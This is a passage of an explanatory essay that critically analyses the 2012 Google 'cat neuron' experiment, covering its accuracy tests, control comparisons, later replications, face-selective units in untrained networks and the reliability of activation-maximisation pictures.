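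The histogram in the main text shows equal numbers of faces and distractors, but the full test had almost two distractors for every face, so the overlap in the histogram understates the number of false alarms in the test. The appendix has histograms for all three units on the complete test sets. Le and colleagues write there that the histograms are "distinctive" for positive and negative images, and that this suggests the network has learned "concept detectors".

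Two distributions can look clearly different and still overlap a great deal. If the activations for cats and for distractors both follow bell curves of the same width, an accuracy of 74.8 per cent implies that the centres of the curves are about 1.2 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.7 for the face unit. On the same assumption, the best threshold for cats gives a hit rate of about 53 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 13 per cent. The miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate because the test has more distractors than cats.

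The bell curves are only a model, but we can use them to check the example of rare cats. If 1 per cent of the pictures were cats, the precision would be about 4 per cent instead of 3. Raising the threshold until only about 9 per cent of cats passed would increase the precision to about 13 per cent. The low precision in the example is therefore not just a result of splitting the errors evenly.

### Cats against random photographs

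Any measure of a unit's selectivity depends on the distractors used in the test. In the face and cat tests, the distractors came from a different collection, ImageNet, whose pictures show all kinds of objects at all sizes. The face pictures were news photographs with the face near the centre, and some had black borders where the crop extended past the edge of the original. The cat pictures were mostly portraits from Flickr. A unit that responds to any large, roundish thing in the middle of the frame, whether a face or a dinner plate, would score above 64.8 per cent on both tests.

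The network never trained on the test images, so it could not have learned the difference between the two collections from them. But the team searched a very large number of units for the one that best separated the collections. Such a search picks up any unit that responds to a difference between them, even if that difference has nothing to do with cats.

The body test is better in this respect. Its positives and negatives came from the same benchmark, with the same kind of camera and street, so differences in photographic source can't explain much of the body unit's 76.7 per cent accuracy. The unit also reached this score on black-and-white street scenes, which look little like the colour stills from YouTube. It could still be detecting something simpler than a human body, since a unit that responds to tall, narrow shapes might do well on upright pedestrians.

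None of the three tests compared the category with things that resemble it. For cats, the obvious comparison would have been dogs, foxes or rabbits, which also have fur and two eyes with a nose between them. Zhang and colleagues chose cats partly because they could represent a larger group of "cat-like animals" with similar face geometry and head shape, and they called animal heads the closest thing there is to a human face. By that reasoning, their cat pictures are well suited to finding a unit for animal faces in general. Showing that the unit is specific to cats would require testing it on other animals.

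Random ImageNet pictures include some animals, but too few to distinguish a cat unit from one that responds to any furry face. ImageNet had more than 20,000 categories, so 18,409 random pictures average less than one per category. Suppose 2 per cent of them, or 368, showed a furry animal's face. A unit that responded to all of these would score at most 1.3 percentage points lower than a cat unit that ignored them.

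The team already had the pictures to test the cat unit on the 13,026 human faces and the face unit on the 10,000 cats, but the paper reports no such result. If the cat unit had responded to most of the human faces, "face with two eyes and a nose" would have been a better name for it. The case for a cat unit would have been considerably stronger than the 74.8 per cent accuracy makes it if the unit had not responded to them.

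Researchers in object detection already knew that randomly chosen negative examples are easy to reject. Keller and colleagues first trained their pedestrian detector with negatives from random street scenes, then collected the regions it had wrongly marked as pedestrians and trained it again with those included. After three rounds, the single-camera version gave about 14 times fewer false alarms while still finding 60 per cent of the pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues also used mistaken detections as negative examples when training the final stage of their cat detector. Both groups used difficult negatives to improve a detector, but such examples are just as useful for finding out what a detector responds to.

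The cat detector also gives an idea of how much better a system could do on these photographs. It found 92 per cent of the cat heads in its test pictures, with 100 false alarms in total. The two results are not directly comparable, because the detector had the harder task of locating each head but had the advantage of learning from thousands of cats with labelled eyes, ears and mouths. Still, they show that systems called "detectors" can vary widely in quality. Zhang and his co-workers also tried their method on a public set of cat photographs that showed whole bodies and few frontal faces, and found that set much harder. The Google team tested its cat unit only on the portraits.

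The face unit's score may have been too low because some of the distractors probably contained faces. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found that many pictures in the ImageNet challenge include people incidentally, although most of its categories have nothing to do with people. When the face unit responded to a face in a distractor, the test counted the response as an error. The size of this effect is unknown. Many of these faces would be small or off to one side, and the unit may not have responded to them.

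### What the team could claim

The face result supports the paper's main claim because it shows that a network trained without labels contained a unit whose activation was clearly higher for faces than for random photographs. The unit's accuracy was 16.9 percentage points higher than that of always answering "no", a margin far too large to come from a lucky draw of test images or from the search over units. The margins for bodies (11.9 points) and cats (10 points) are smaller, but they are also much too large to be due to chance.

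The team could also claim that the cat unit responded to a class of pictures rather than to one animal. Even at the lowest hit rate the score allows, about 2,800 different cat pictures took it above its threshold. By a similar calculation, the face unit responded to at least 6,255 of the face pictures. The face collection averages 2.3 pictures per person, so these must show many different people.

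The paper also calls the face unit "highly selective", which is harder to justify. This may be true if most of the unit's errors were missed faces, but a unit that responded to 28 per cent of random photographs would have had the same accuracy. The paper concludes that the network "learns" the concepts of cat faces and human bodies. For cats, this claim needs evidence that the unit responds less to other animals, which the test didn't provide. It would be more accurate to say that the cat unit responded more strongly to front-facing cat portraits than to random photographs, and that its activation alone was enough to sort about three-quarters of the test images correctly.

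## Whether the selectivity came from learning

A unit can separate cat portraits from random photographs without having learned anything. A unit with random weights computes an arbitrary property of its input, such as how much brighter the upper left is than the middle, and the two photo collections differ on average in many such properties. Most of these properties would barely separate the collections, but a search through 125,000 units will find one that separates them somewhat. A larger test set doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces the effect of chance but not the average differences between the collections.

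The scores of the cat, face and body units therefore need to be compared with the best score that the same search finds in an untrained network.

### The same network before training

The team ran its search on the network before training, when the weights were still random. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* reports that the best untrained unit scored 67.0 per cent on faces, 66.5 on bodies and 66.0 on cats. Always answering "no" scores 64.8, so the search alone gained about one to two points. Training added another 14.7 points for faces, 10.2 for bodies and 8.8 for cats, which is close to nine-tenths of each trained unit's margin over always answering "no".

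This comparison is well matched because the untrained network had the same number of units, the same windows, pooling and normalisation, and the same test images. Luck, the size of the search and differences between photo collections could raise its score just as they could the trained network's. The paper gives only one figure per category, so it is unclear how much the best score varies between random starts, but the variation would have to be very large to close gaps of this size.

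Accuracy probably makes the untrained units look weaker than they were. When only 35 per cent of the images belong to the category, a unit needs a fairly large difference in activation before any threshold does much better than answering "no" every time. If activations follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier, a score of 66.0 per cent means the average activations for cats and distractors were about 0.5 standard deviations apart before training, compared with 1.2 after. For faces, the distance was about 0.6 before training and 1.7 after. By this measure, the untrained network already had about two-fifths of the final separation for cats and a third for faces.

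### Templates, shallow layers and other methods

The team made several other comparisons, and each removes a different ingredient. The table gives the best score for each, in per cent.

| What the team searched | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "no") | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Untrained network | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| First layer only | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
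| Autoencoder, three layers | 72.3 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Autoencoder, six layers | 70.9 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| K-means | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Network trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Full network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

The linear filters test how well a single stored picture can work as a detector. Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches, each the size of a test image, from the training images and measured how closely each patch matched each test image. They treated the degree of match as a unit's activation. Their face detector had flagged just under 3 per cent of random patches, so a few thousand of these filters may have been pictures of faces, and the best-performing filter probably was one.

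For faces, this crude method gained 9.2 points over always answering "no", more than half of the full network's gain. The face pictures were cropped uniformly, which suits a template. For cats, the best filter gained only 3 points of the network's 10, and for bodies 3.3 of 11.9. (The paper's text gives 67.2 per cent for the cat filter instead of 67.8.) Although the face unit has the highest score of the three, simple matching can achieve a larger share of its gain.

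For bodies and cats, the best unit in a trained first layer scored only about one point higher than the best unit in the whole untrained network. Almost all the gain from learning therefore came from the later layers. This fits the earlier explanation of why a cat unit should form.

When the team trained the network again without contrast normalisation, the face score fell by 3.2 points and the cat score fell by 5.5, more than half of the cat score's margin over always answering "no". The best cat unit was then only 1.5 points better than the best linear filter. Engineers designed the normalisation step, and training doesn't change it. The cat unit's selectivity came from learning in the sense that it was absent before training, but learning produced much less of it without normalisation.

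The best units from the two rival unsupervised methods, autoencoders and K-means, did better than the untrained network, but none scored above 68.5 per cent on cats. Learning without labels was therefore not enough by itself, but the comparison doesn't show which difference between the methods mattered. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* reports that the autoencoders used a different activation function, and that K-means worked on images shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, with 30,000 cluster centres, to reduce computation. The team adjusted the settings of both methods to get the best results its resources allowed, though it had more reason to perfect its own.

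The network was also trained with labels to sort ImageNet pictures into categories. With about 22,000 categories, it was right 13.6 per cent of the time when it started from random weights, and 15.8 per cent when it started from weights learned from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures. With about 10,000 categories, the figures were 16.1 and 19.2 per cent. Unlabelled learning therefore also helped with a task other than the three tests, but most of the performance on this task came from the labels and the architecture.

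### Training without faces

None of these comparisons shows that the network needed to see faces to form a face unit. Training on pictures of anything might produce units that respond to roundish objects with dark spots. The team tested this by running the OpenCV face detector over the training images, removing every image in which it found a face, and training the network again. The best unit then scored 72.5 per cent on the face test, down from 81.7.

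Removing faces from the training images eliminated 9.2 of the 14.7 points that training had added, leaving 5.5. This is the best evidence in the paper that the face unit's selectivity depended on the content of the training images. Le and colleagues describe the new score as being as low as that of simple linear filters, and it is slightly lower than the best filter's 74.0 per cent.

At least two explanations are possible for the 5.5 points that remained. The network may have learned general features, from pets, dolls and other objects, that also help with faces. It may also have learned from faces that the OpenCV detector missed, probably profiles, tilted heads and partly hidden faces. In that case, the unit depended on faces more than the experiment suggests. But the missed faces would have differed from the test faces, because a face detector had selected those too.

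Removing images with faces also removes hair, shoulders and living rooms, and it makes the training set smaller. The paper doesn't say how many images were removed. It also doesn't report retraining the network with the same number of images removed at random, which would have accounted for the change in size, or running the body and cat tests on the network trained without faces. If those scores had stayed near 77 and 75 per cent while the face score fell, a general loss of quality could not have been the cause.

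The team did not run the same experiment for cats. Zhang and colleagues had built a cat detector, but removing the cats and retraining the network would have taken another three days on a thousand machines. Without that experiment, the cat unit's score may have come partly from training on images of dogs, or even of human faces, which were far more likely to appear in the training images than any one kind of pet. The comparison with the untrained network shows that the cat unit's selectivity came from training, but not that it came from pictures of cats.

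### Random crops and a simpler method

At about the same time, Adam Coates, Andrej Karpathy and Ng, who was also on the Google team, found face-selective units at Stanford with a different learning method and much less computing power. They described the work in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012). They took the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, shrank them to 128 by 96 pixels, removed the colour and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random places and scales. Most patches showed clutter or part of an object, and the group estimated that far fewer than one in a thousand contained a well-framed face.

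Their method alternates two steps. The first is a form of K-means, which finds a set of filters such that each patch closely resembles one of them:

minimise Σᵢ ‖D c⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖²

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is a patch and D is the list of filters, each of length one. The code c⁽ⁱ⁾ can have only one nonzero entry, so each patch is represented by a single filter, scaled up or down. The computer assigns every patch to its best filter, adjusts the filters to fit their patches better, and repeats.

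The second step groups similar filters. It starts from a randomly chosen filter, adds every filter within a certain distance of it, then adds every filter within that distance of any member, repeating until none is left or the group becomes too wide. A group can therefore contain quite different filters if a chain of intermediate ones connects them. The group's output is the response of its strongest member, which makes it tolerant of the variation along the chain. The Google network instead started with fixed pools and fitted its filters to them.

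The researchers applied the first step to squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which gave 6,400 filters, mostly edges. The second step combined these filters into 128 groups. A patch contains 16 of these squares, so 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers describe it. K-means then learned 150,000 filters from these descriptions, and a last round of grouping combined some of them.

The large number of filters matters because faces are rare. With 57 million patches and 150,000 filters, each filter covers 380 patches on average. If one patch in a thousand showed a face, there would be 57,000 face patches, enough for many face filters. With only 1,000 filters, each would cover 57,000 patches on average, so the face patches would equal only one filter's average share and would probably be mixed with other things.

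Training took three days on 30 machines with 240 processor cores, compared with 16,000 cores for the Google network. The group then tested each unit on tens of thousands of faces and several hundred thousand other images. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate as the threshold falls. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and a unit with no selectivity scores about the share of faces in the test set, which was well below half here. These scores are not comparable with the Google accuracies.

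The best unit scored 86 per cent, and the best unit after the final grouping scored 80. A linear filter that the group trained on half of the labelled pictures scored 77 per cent, so a feature learned without labels did better than one learned with them. But the filter was at a disadvantage because it worked directly on pixels, where almost any single filter detects faces poorly. The researchers had also used labels to pick the best of their 150,000 features.

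Another control shows what the earlier layers contributed. K-means can find faces when its input already tolerates small shifts, but when it worked directly on whole patches, without the first round of filters and groups, it learned only edges and arcs. Its best unit scored about 45 per cent. Even on a smaller collection with more faces, it reached only 64 per cent. The lack of earlier layers may explain why K-means did badly in the Google team's comparison, where it probably also worked without them.

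The experiment also answers the doubt that Google's network may have relied on how people frame their videos. Coates (2012) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, that a 200-by-200-pixel still is much more likely to contain a whole object than a small random crop is. Face units formed even from the crops, so well-framed objects aren't necessary.

But Coates, Karpathy and Ng searched only for faces, the most common object in their thumbnails, and report no unit for cats, bodies or anything else. They conclude that "almost any" implementation of existing ideas that can run at large scale is enough to discover such features. The thesis makes the weaker claim that such implementations can discover them, which fits the evidence better. The paper ends with a remaining puzzle, how to scale such methods up to capture more kinds of object.

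### A repetition on three machines

The closest repetition of the Google experiment came a year later and included cats. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) wanted to show that networks of this size did not require a Google data centre. They used ordinary "commodity off-the-shelf" (COTS) servers, each with four graphics processors, and fast links between them. Three of them could train a network of a billion connections in a couple of days.

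The network closely followed the Google design. The group trained it on ten million YouTube thumbnails, cropped to the central square. A thumbnail is meant to represent its video, so faces and animals may be larger and more central than in random frames. The group also changed the training objective slightly. It used the same weights for encoding and decoding and required every filter to have length one, which closes the gap noted earlier in the 2012 formula.

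The group used the Google team's measure, accuracy at the best threshold, and weighted the test images to give nearly the same proportion of faces. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Best unit for | Always "no" | Untrained network | 1.8 billion connections | 11.2 billion connections | Google network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7 | 64.8 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| Upper bodies (Google: whole bodies) | 64.7 | 64.8 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 76.7 |
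| Cats | 64.7 | 64.8 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 74.8 |

All three kinds of unit appeared again, and the untrained network did barely better than always answering "no" on each test. Training added 8.2 points for cats, close to the 8.8 in the Google network, and considerably more for faces than it had there. The replication was not fully independent, since Ng worked on both projects and Le helped the group reproduce his results. But the software, hardware and training images were all different, so an error in Google's code or a chance effect of its random starting weights can't explain the original finding.

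The larger network is evidence against the idea that more scale produces more selectivity. It had about six times as many connections and trained on the same images, but its best units were less selective in all three categories. The cat unit scored 3.6 points lower and the body unit 5.7 points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger network also had larger filters in its upper stages, and adjusting the settings improved the scores a little. Even so, the group called the result surprising and suggested that networks this large might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

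They report in a footnote that training all the stages of the network together, as the Google team had done, lowered the value of the training objective but did not improve the units' scores. Getting better at the objective therefore didn't make the units more selective. This is what one would expect if the objective allows a cat unit to form but doesn't require one.

### Selective units in networks that never learned

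Later work on untrained networks suggests that face selectivity may not require learning. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly permuted the weights of AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012, and reported that some units in its last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces. In a longer study, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, the same group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) drew all the weights at random for each of 100 networks.

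Their test controlled the pictures more carefully than Google's had. It used greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five categories. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer qualified, or about 0.6 per cent. Chance alone would produce no more than about 20. The face-selective units also responded more to new faces than to other objects, and less to faces with misplaced parts. Many kept responding to faces despite changes in position, size and angle, which the researchers attribute to the layered, convolutional design.

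This can be true even though the best units in the untrained networks of 2012 and 2013 barely beat a constant "no", mainly because the studies differ in what counts as selective. With 200 pictures per category, the significance test that Baek and colleagues used can detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If activations follow bell curves, a unit that only just passes would score about 65.0 per cent on the Google face test, 0.2 points above a constant "no". The best untrained unit in the Google network, with a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, would pass easily. Random networks can therefore contain many weakly selective units that barely beat a constant "no" on a test with 35 per cent faces.

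Baek and colleagues also compared their units with 158 cells recorded from monkeys. They measured selectivity with an index: the difference between the average responses to faces and to other objects, divided by the typical spread of responses. The typical value of this index did not differ significantly between the units and the cells, although the two distributions had different shapes. A unit can therefore be as selective as a real face cell by this index and still be a poor face detector.

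These networks had units selective for other objects as well as faces. In one analysis, the group examined 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Among the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, it found selective units for 39. Categories tended to have more selective units when their pictures produced responses that were similar to one another and different from the responses to other pictures. The group suggests that random filters can most easily separate objects with a simple, distinctive layout.

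The choice of categories affects such counts. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that experiments using only a few kinds of image do not settle what a brain region responds to. It adds that studies with deep networks often repeat this design, and so confirm the simple account instead of testing it. A unit that responds more strongly to faces than to chairs, flowers, horns and hands may respond more strongly still to something the experiment left out.

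Baek and colleagues then trained their networks, with labels, on three sets of images. After training on ImageNet with recognisable faces removed, the remaining face units were less selective than those in the untrained network. After training on ImageNet with an added face category, they were more selective, though fewer in number. Training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but no face category, also lowered selectivity. The first two results agree with the Google control, in which removing faces lowered the best unit's accuracy by 9.2 points. The result for ordinary ImageNet differs from the Google finding, perhaps because naming other objects requires little information about faces, whereas reconstructing an image requires information about everything in it.

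These studies show that a unit's stronger response to faces than to other things doesn't prove that it learned about faces. A network's layers and random weights can produce a weak preference without training. But they don't explain a score of 81.7 or 88.2 per cent, which no untrained network in the 2012 and 2013 experiments came near, or the drop when faces were missing from the training set. The objection that selectivity can arise without learning is a little stronger for cats, because the trained unit's separation was smaller and nobody has shown that it shrinks when cats are removed from the training set.

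They are a bigger problem for the suggestion that a baby might learn to group faces simply by seeing many of them. If random wiring already produces a slight preference for faces, some of that grouping could be there before the baby has seen any. Baek and colleagues propose that the brain starts with a rough preference that experience later sharpens, but they caution that an untrained network's preference may not be the same as the tuning found in adult animals.

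## What the cat picture shows, and how invariant the units were

The team looked for each unit's preferred stimulus, the image that activates it most, because the accuracy scores and controls don't show what in an image a unit responded to. They ranked the test images by activation and displayed the top ones. They also computed an image from scratch, which is how the famous cat picture was made.

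### The top of the ranking

For the face unit, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* shows the 48 test images with the highest activations, and its appendix has similar displays for cats and bodies. The team argues that a large test set makes this a reliable way to find images close to a unit's optimal stimulus, but admits that the method "may suffer from fitting to noise". An image can rank highly by accident, perhaps because its background activates the unit, and a viewer can't tell such accidents from features the unit responds to in general.

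A bigger problem with such displays is that they make a unit look much better than it is. Forty-eight images are less than 0.2 per cent of either the face or the cat test set. Suppose again that the activations for cats and distractors follow bell curves of equal width, 1.2 standard deviations apart for the trained cat unit. Its top 48 images would then include about 47 cats, although the unit sorts a quarter of all the test images wrongly. The best cat unit in the untrained network, with a separation of about 0.5 standard deviations, would have about 35 cats in its top 48. A unit whose activation was unrelated to cats would have about 17, because 35 per cent of the test images show cats.

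The method also leaves the interpretation to the viewer. Erhan, Bengio and co-workers at the University of Montreal had pointed out in 2009 that it isn't clear how many top images to keep or how to combine them. The viewer wants to know what the images have in common, but it is hard to tell by looking which part of each image caused the high activation. If all 48 images show a cat's face, they also all show fur, two dark spots and a roundish outline, any of which might have caused it.

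### Computing a preferred stimulus

The Montreal group proposed a more general search. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) treat the image itself as the thing to adjust and look for the one that activates a chosen unit most, whether or not such an image exists in any collection. They called this activation maximisation. In the Google paper the problem appears as

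x* = arg min f(x; W, H), subject to ‖x‖₂ = 1

Here x is the image written as a list of numbers, f is the activation of the chosen unit, and W and H are the network's weights, which stay fixed. Both the preprint and the conference version print "arg min", which means the input for which f is smallest, so the formula as printed gives the image that the unit responds to least. This must be a slip, because the sentence before the formula describes finding the input that "maximizes the output". Erhan and colleagues wrote "arg max", as did a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). The slip may come from the habit of stating such problems as minimisations, which would require a minus sign in front of f.

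The constraint ‖x‖₂ = 1 means that the squares of all the numbers in x add up to 1. For example, if a filter in the first layer has weights 3 and 4, the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the highest response any image of that length can produce. The image (1, 0) gives only 3. Without the constraint, the image (6, 8) would give 50 and (60, 80) would give 500, so there would be no best image. With it, the best image has the same proportions as the filter's weights. The best image for a unit in the top layer can't be read from its weights in this way, because pooling and normalisation come in between. Normalisation also removes most of the effect of overall contrast, so the constraint probably matters less there.

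The team solved the problem by "projected gradient descent with line search". The computer starts with an image and works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. It changes all the pixels accordingly, trying different step lengths, and then rescales the image to length 1. Only the image changes, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. The computer repeats these steps until the activation stops rising.

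For the cat unit, the procedure produced a blurry image of a cat's face seen from the front. The optimisation generated this image without using any training images, so it is neither a photograph nor an average of the cats in the training data. It isn't a stored memory of a cat either, because the network stores weights, not the images it was trained on. Google's web page for *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* carries the label "Cat and face detectors", but the picture is only one possible input to a detector.

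The computed picture adds to the evidence from the accuracy score. The team used labelled photographs to choose the unit, but the optimisation that followed used neither labels nor photographs. If the unit had only detected some difference in style between the cat portraits and the ImageNet pictures, its optimum would be unlikely to look like a cat. The picture is therefore fairly good evidence that the arrangement of a cat's face, or something close to it, drives the unit strongly.

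The picture is weaker evidence that the unit prefers cats to other furry animals. Readers see it with its caption, and the paper reports no test in which people said what they saw without knowing the caption. Researchers in Bristol later collected human ratings of such images, but from another network.

### One hill among several

The team admits that activation maximisation "can be susceptible to local minima". Since the procedure maximises, the problem is easier to picture with hills: it always climbs from where it is, so it can end on a low hill while a higher one lies elsewhere. A unit that responded strongly to both cats and car headlights would have at least two hills, and a single run would find only one.

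As a check, Erhan and colleagues started from nine random images per unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. They suggested that if the results differed, one could show all of them. Their networks were much smaller than Google's and worked on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, so the result may not hold for a network with a billion connections. The Google paper presents a single optimum for each unit and doesn't give the number of starting images.

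Erhan and colleagues also fed each computed pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly it activated the other units. Most patterns were fairly specific to the unit they had been computed for. The Google paper doesn't report this check, which would have shown whether the computed cat also activated the face unit. That is one of the comparisons missing from the accuracy tests.

### What an optimum cannot show

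Even a perfect search would find only a unit's preferred stimulus, the image that activates it most. It wouldn't show what else activates the unit, or how many cat images don't activate it.

Two units could both give 10 for the computed cat but respond differently to photographs. The first might give 6 for most photographs of cats and close to 0 for everything else, while the second might give 6 for a third of the cats and also for dogs, owls and round cushions. Activation maximisation would produce the same picture for both, but only the first would be a good cat detector. Telling them apart requires activations for ordinary photographs, which the histograms and the accuracy score are based on.

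In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) had already warned that the Halle Berry neuron might respond to unrelated things if tested with more pictures. The 2012 paper nevertheless states that its pictures "confirm" that the network learns the concepts of faces, cat faces and human bodies.

### Ten faces, shifted, resized and turned

A good detector should also keep responding when the object moves, changes size or turns. This property, invariance, is part of the strict definition of a grandmother cell.

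To test how invariant the face unit was, the team shifted and resized ten face images by interpolating between pixels, then plotted the unit's average response against the amount of change. For turning heads, it used ten sequences from the Sheffield Face Database, each showing a different person. The heads turn by up to 90 degrees, to full profile, according to the conference version of *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. The photographs are black and white, and the team fed them in as if they were colour pictures. The team concluded from the plots that the unit is robust to changes of size and to turning, two kinds of invariance that are hard to build into a network by hand.

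The turning test is the most informative, because the faces in the accuracy test included few side views. But ten faces are a small sample. If seven of the ten kept activating the unit after some change, the true share among all faces could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The average also hides differences between faces, since an average response of 3 could mean that every face gives 3, or that five give 6 and five give nothing.

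A steady response is only impressive in a unit that stays quiet for other things. A unit that is always on would pass any test of invariance. Goodfellow and colleagues had dealt with this by dividing one firing rate by another:

S = L / G

G is the share of random inputs that push a unit above its threshold, which is set so that G is about 1 per cent. L is the share of changed versions of the unit's most strongly activating inputs that push it above the same threshold. If a unit fires for 40 per cent of the changed versions, its score S is L/G = 0.40/0.01 = 40. A unit that fires at random scores 1, because it responds to the changed versions no more often than to random inputs.

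With this measure, they found that ordinary autoencoders became only modestly more invariant with added layers, and suggested that stacking layers was not enough. A network with pooling improved far more. The Google network also has pooling, so the face unit's tolerance fits that finding. The 2012 plots, however, show average responses that were not normalized. The separate histograms partly compensate, but a score like S would have combined tolerance and selectivity and allowed a comparison with other networks.

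The paper reports these tests only for the face unit, but its conclusion lists the detectors for faces, human bodies and cat faces and then claims that "these neurons naturally capture complex invariances", including invariance to changes of size and to turning. The only support for this claim about the cat unit is indirect. The portraits that pushed the unit above its threshold must have varied somewhat in size and angle, though few were side views. How it responded to a cat in profile, or to one moved a few pixels to the left, is unknown.

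### Whether such pictures help people predict a unit

Researchers kept using activation maximisation after 2012 and changed it to get better-looking results. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) explains that earlier versions had produced less recognisable images, and introduces several regularisers, which are extra rules that steer the optimisation towards clearer pictures. Some of what looks natural in these pictures may come from the rules rather than from the unit. The 2012 cat is less open to this objection, because the only constraint the 2012 paper mentions is the one on length.

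For years, people judged these pictures mainly by looking at them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how useful they were. They tested feature maps in Inception V1, an image network trained with labels. A feature map is a group of units that apply the same filter all over the image. Participants saw pictures that activated a map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

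In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with computed pictures. They were right 92 per cent of the time, and answered almost four seconds faster, with ordinary photographs from the top and bottom of the ranking, which the group had intended as a simple baseline. They were close to chance without any reference pictures. Computed pictures therefore contain information about a unit, but the top-ranked images, which the 2012 team also displayed, contain more.

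A second experiment, with 23 participants, included a condition that showed only one strongly activating picture, which is closer to how most people saw the cat unit. Accuracy fell to about 64 per cent with a computed picture and 73 per cent with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. Picking feature maps whose pictures looked especially clear didn't help much either, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good ones.

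These results are for the easiest possible questions, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the ranking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Photographs again helped more than computed pictures, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, by then almost a decade old.

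For two of the networks, they also made the questions slightly harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with computed pictures and also fell sharply with photographs. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most, but this helped little with images only slightly further down the ranking.

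This matters for the cat unit because its accuracy depends on images much further down the ranking. On the bell-curve model, about 27 per cent of the cat test images lie above the best threshold, compared with 1 per cent above the 99th percentile. The networks differ too much to apply the numbers directly, but the computed cat is probably a poor guide to the images near the threshold, where the unit makes most of its mistakes.

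### How a picture can mislead

A computed picture can also completely misrepresent a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building networks that produce misleading visualisations. One of their circuits contains a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images being generated by activation maximisation. The circuit passes on the response of a feather-detecting unit for photographs and of a doughnut-detecting unit for computed images. Visualising the final unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception V1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

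Nobody has suggested that Google's network contained anything like this, but the example proves that a unit can behave differently on computed images and on photographs. The group then looked for signs of this in an unaltered Inception V1. They computed pictures for its output units, where the correct category is known, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for photographs. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for a computed picture resembled those for photographs of its own category about as little as those for photographs of other categories. The similarity rose only in the last third.

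Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one method of making pictures. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the 82 per cent in the earlier experiment unless the pictures capture at least part of what matters. But the result does show that a picture can activate the right unit by an unusual route through the network. One could check the computed cat by feeding it back into the Google network and comparing the activations in each layer with those for cat photographs. The 2012 paper does not report this comparison, or how strongly the computed cat activates the unit compared with the best photograph.

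The group also stated the logical limit as a theorem. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and knows both activations. If they always guess the value halfway between the two activations, they are never off by more than half the range. The theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because there is always another unit with the same two images and activations for which the method's prediction is at least that far off on some image.

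For example, two units could respond to the brightness x of a single pixel, from 0 to 1, with one computing x and the other x¹⁰. Both respond least at 0 and most at 1, so their preferred stimuli are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, the first gives 0.9 and the second about 0.35. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so pictures may still be useful for the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures together with real photographs to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The Google team showed real images alongside the computed ones, but used both for confirmation.

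*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined scores that compare a proposed concept with a unit's activations over a whole set of inputs. These scores therefore also reflect misses and false alarms, which a preferred stimulus does not show.

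## How the result was received

John Markoff reported the experiment in the *New York Times* on 25 June 2012, and Google published Dean and Ng's blog post the next day. The BBC, American public radio and the computing press covered it within days. These reports and interviews made the cat unit famous, but they sometimes differ from the paper.

### What the team told reporters

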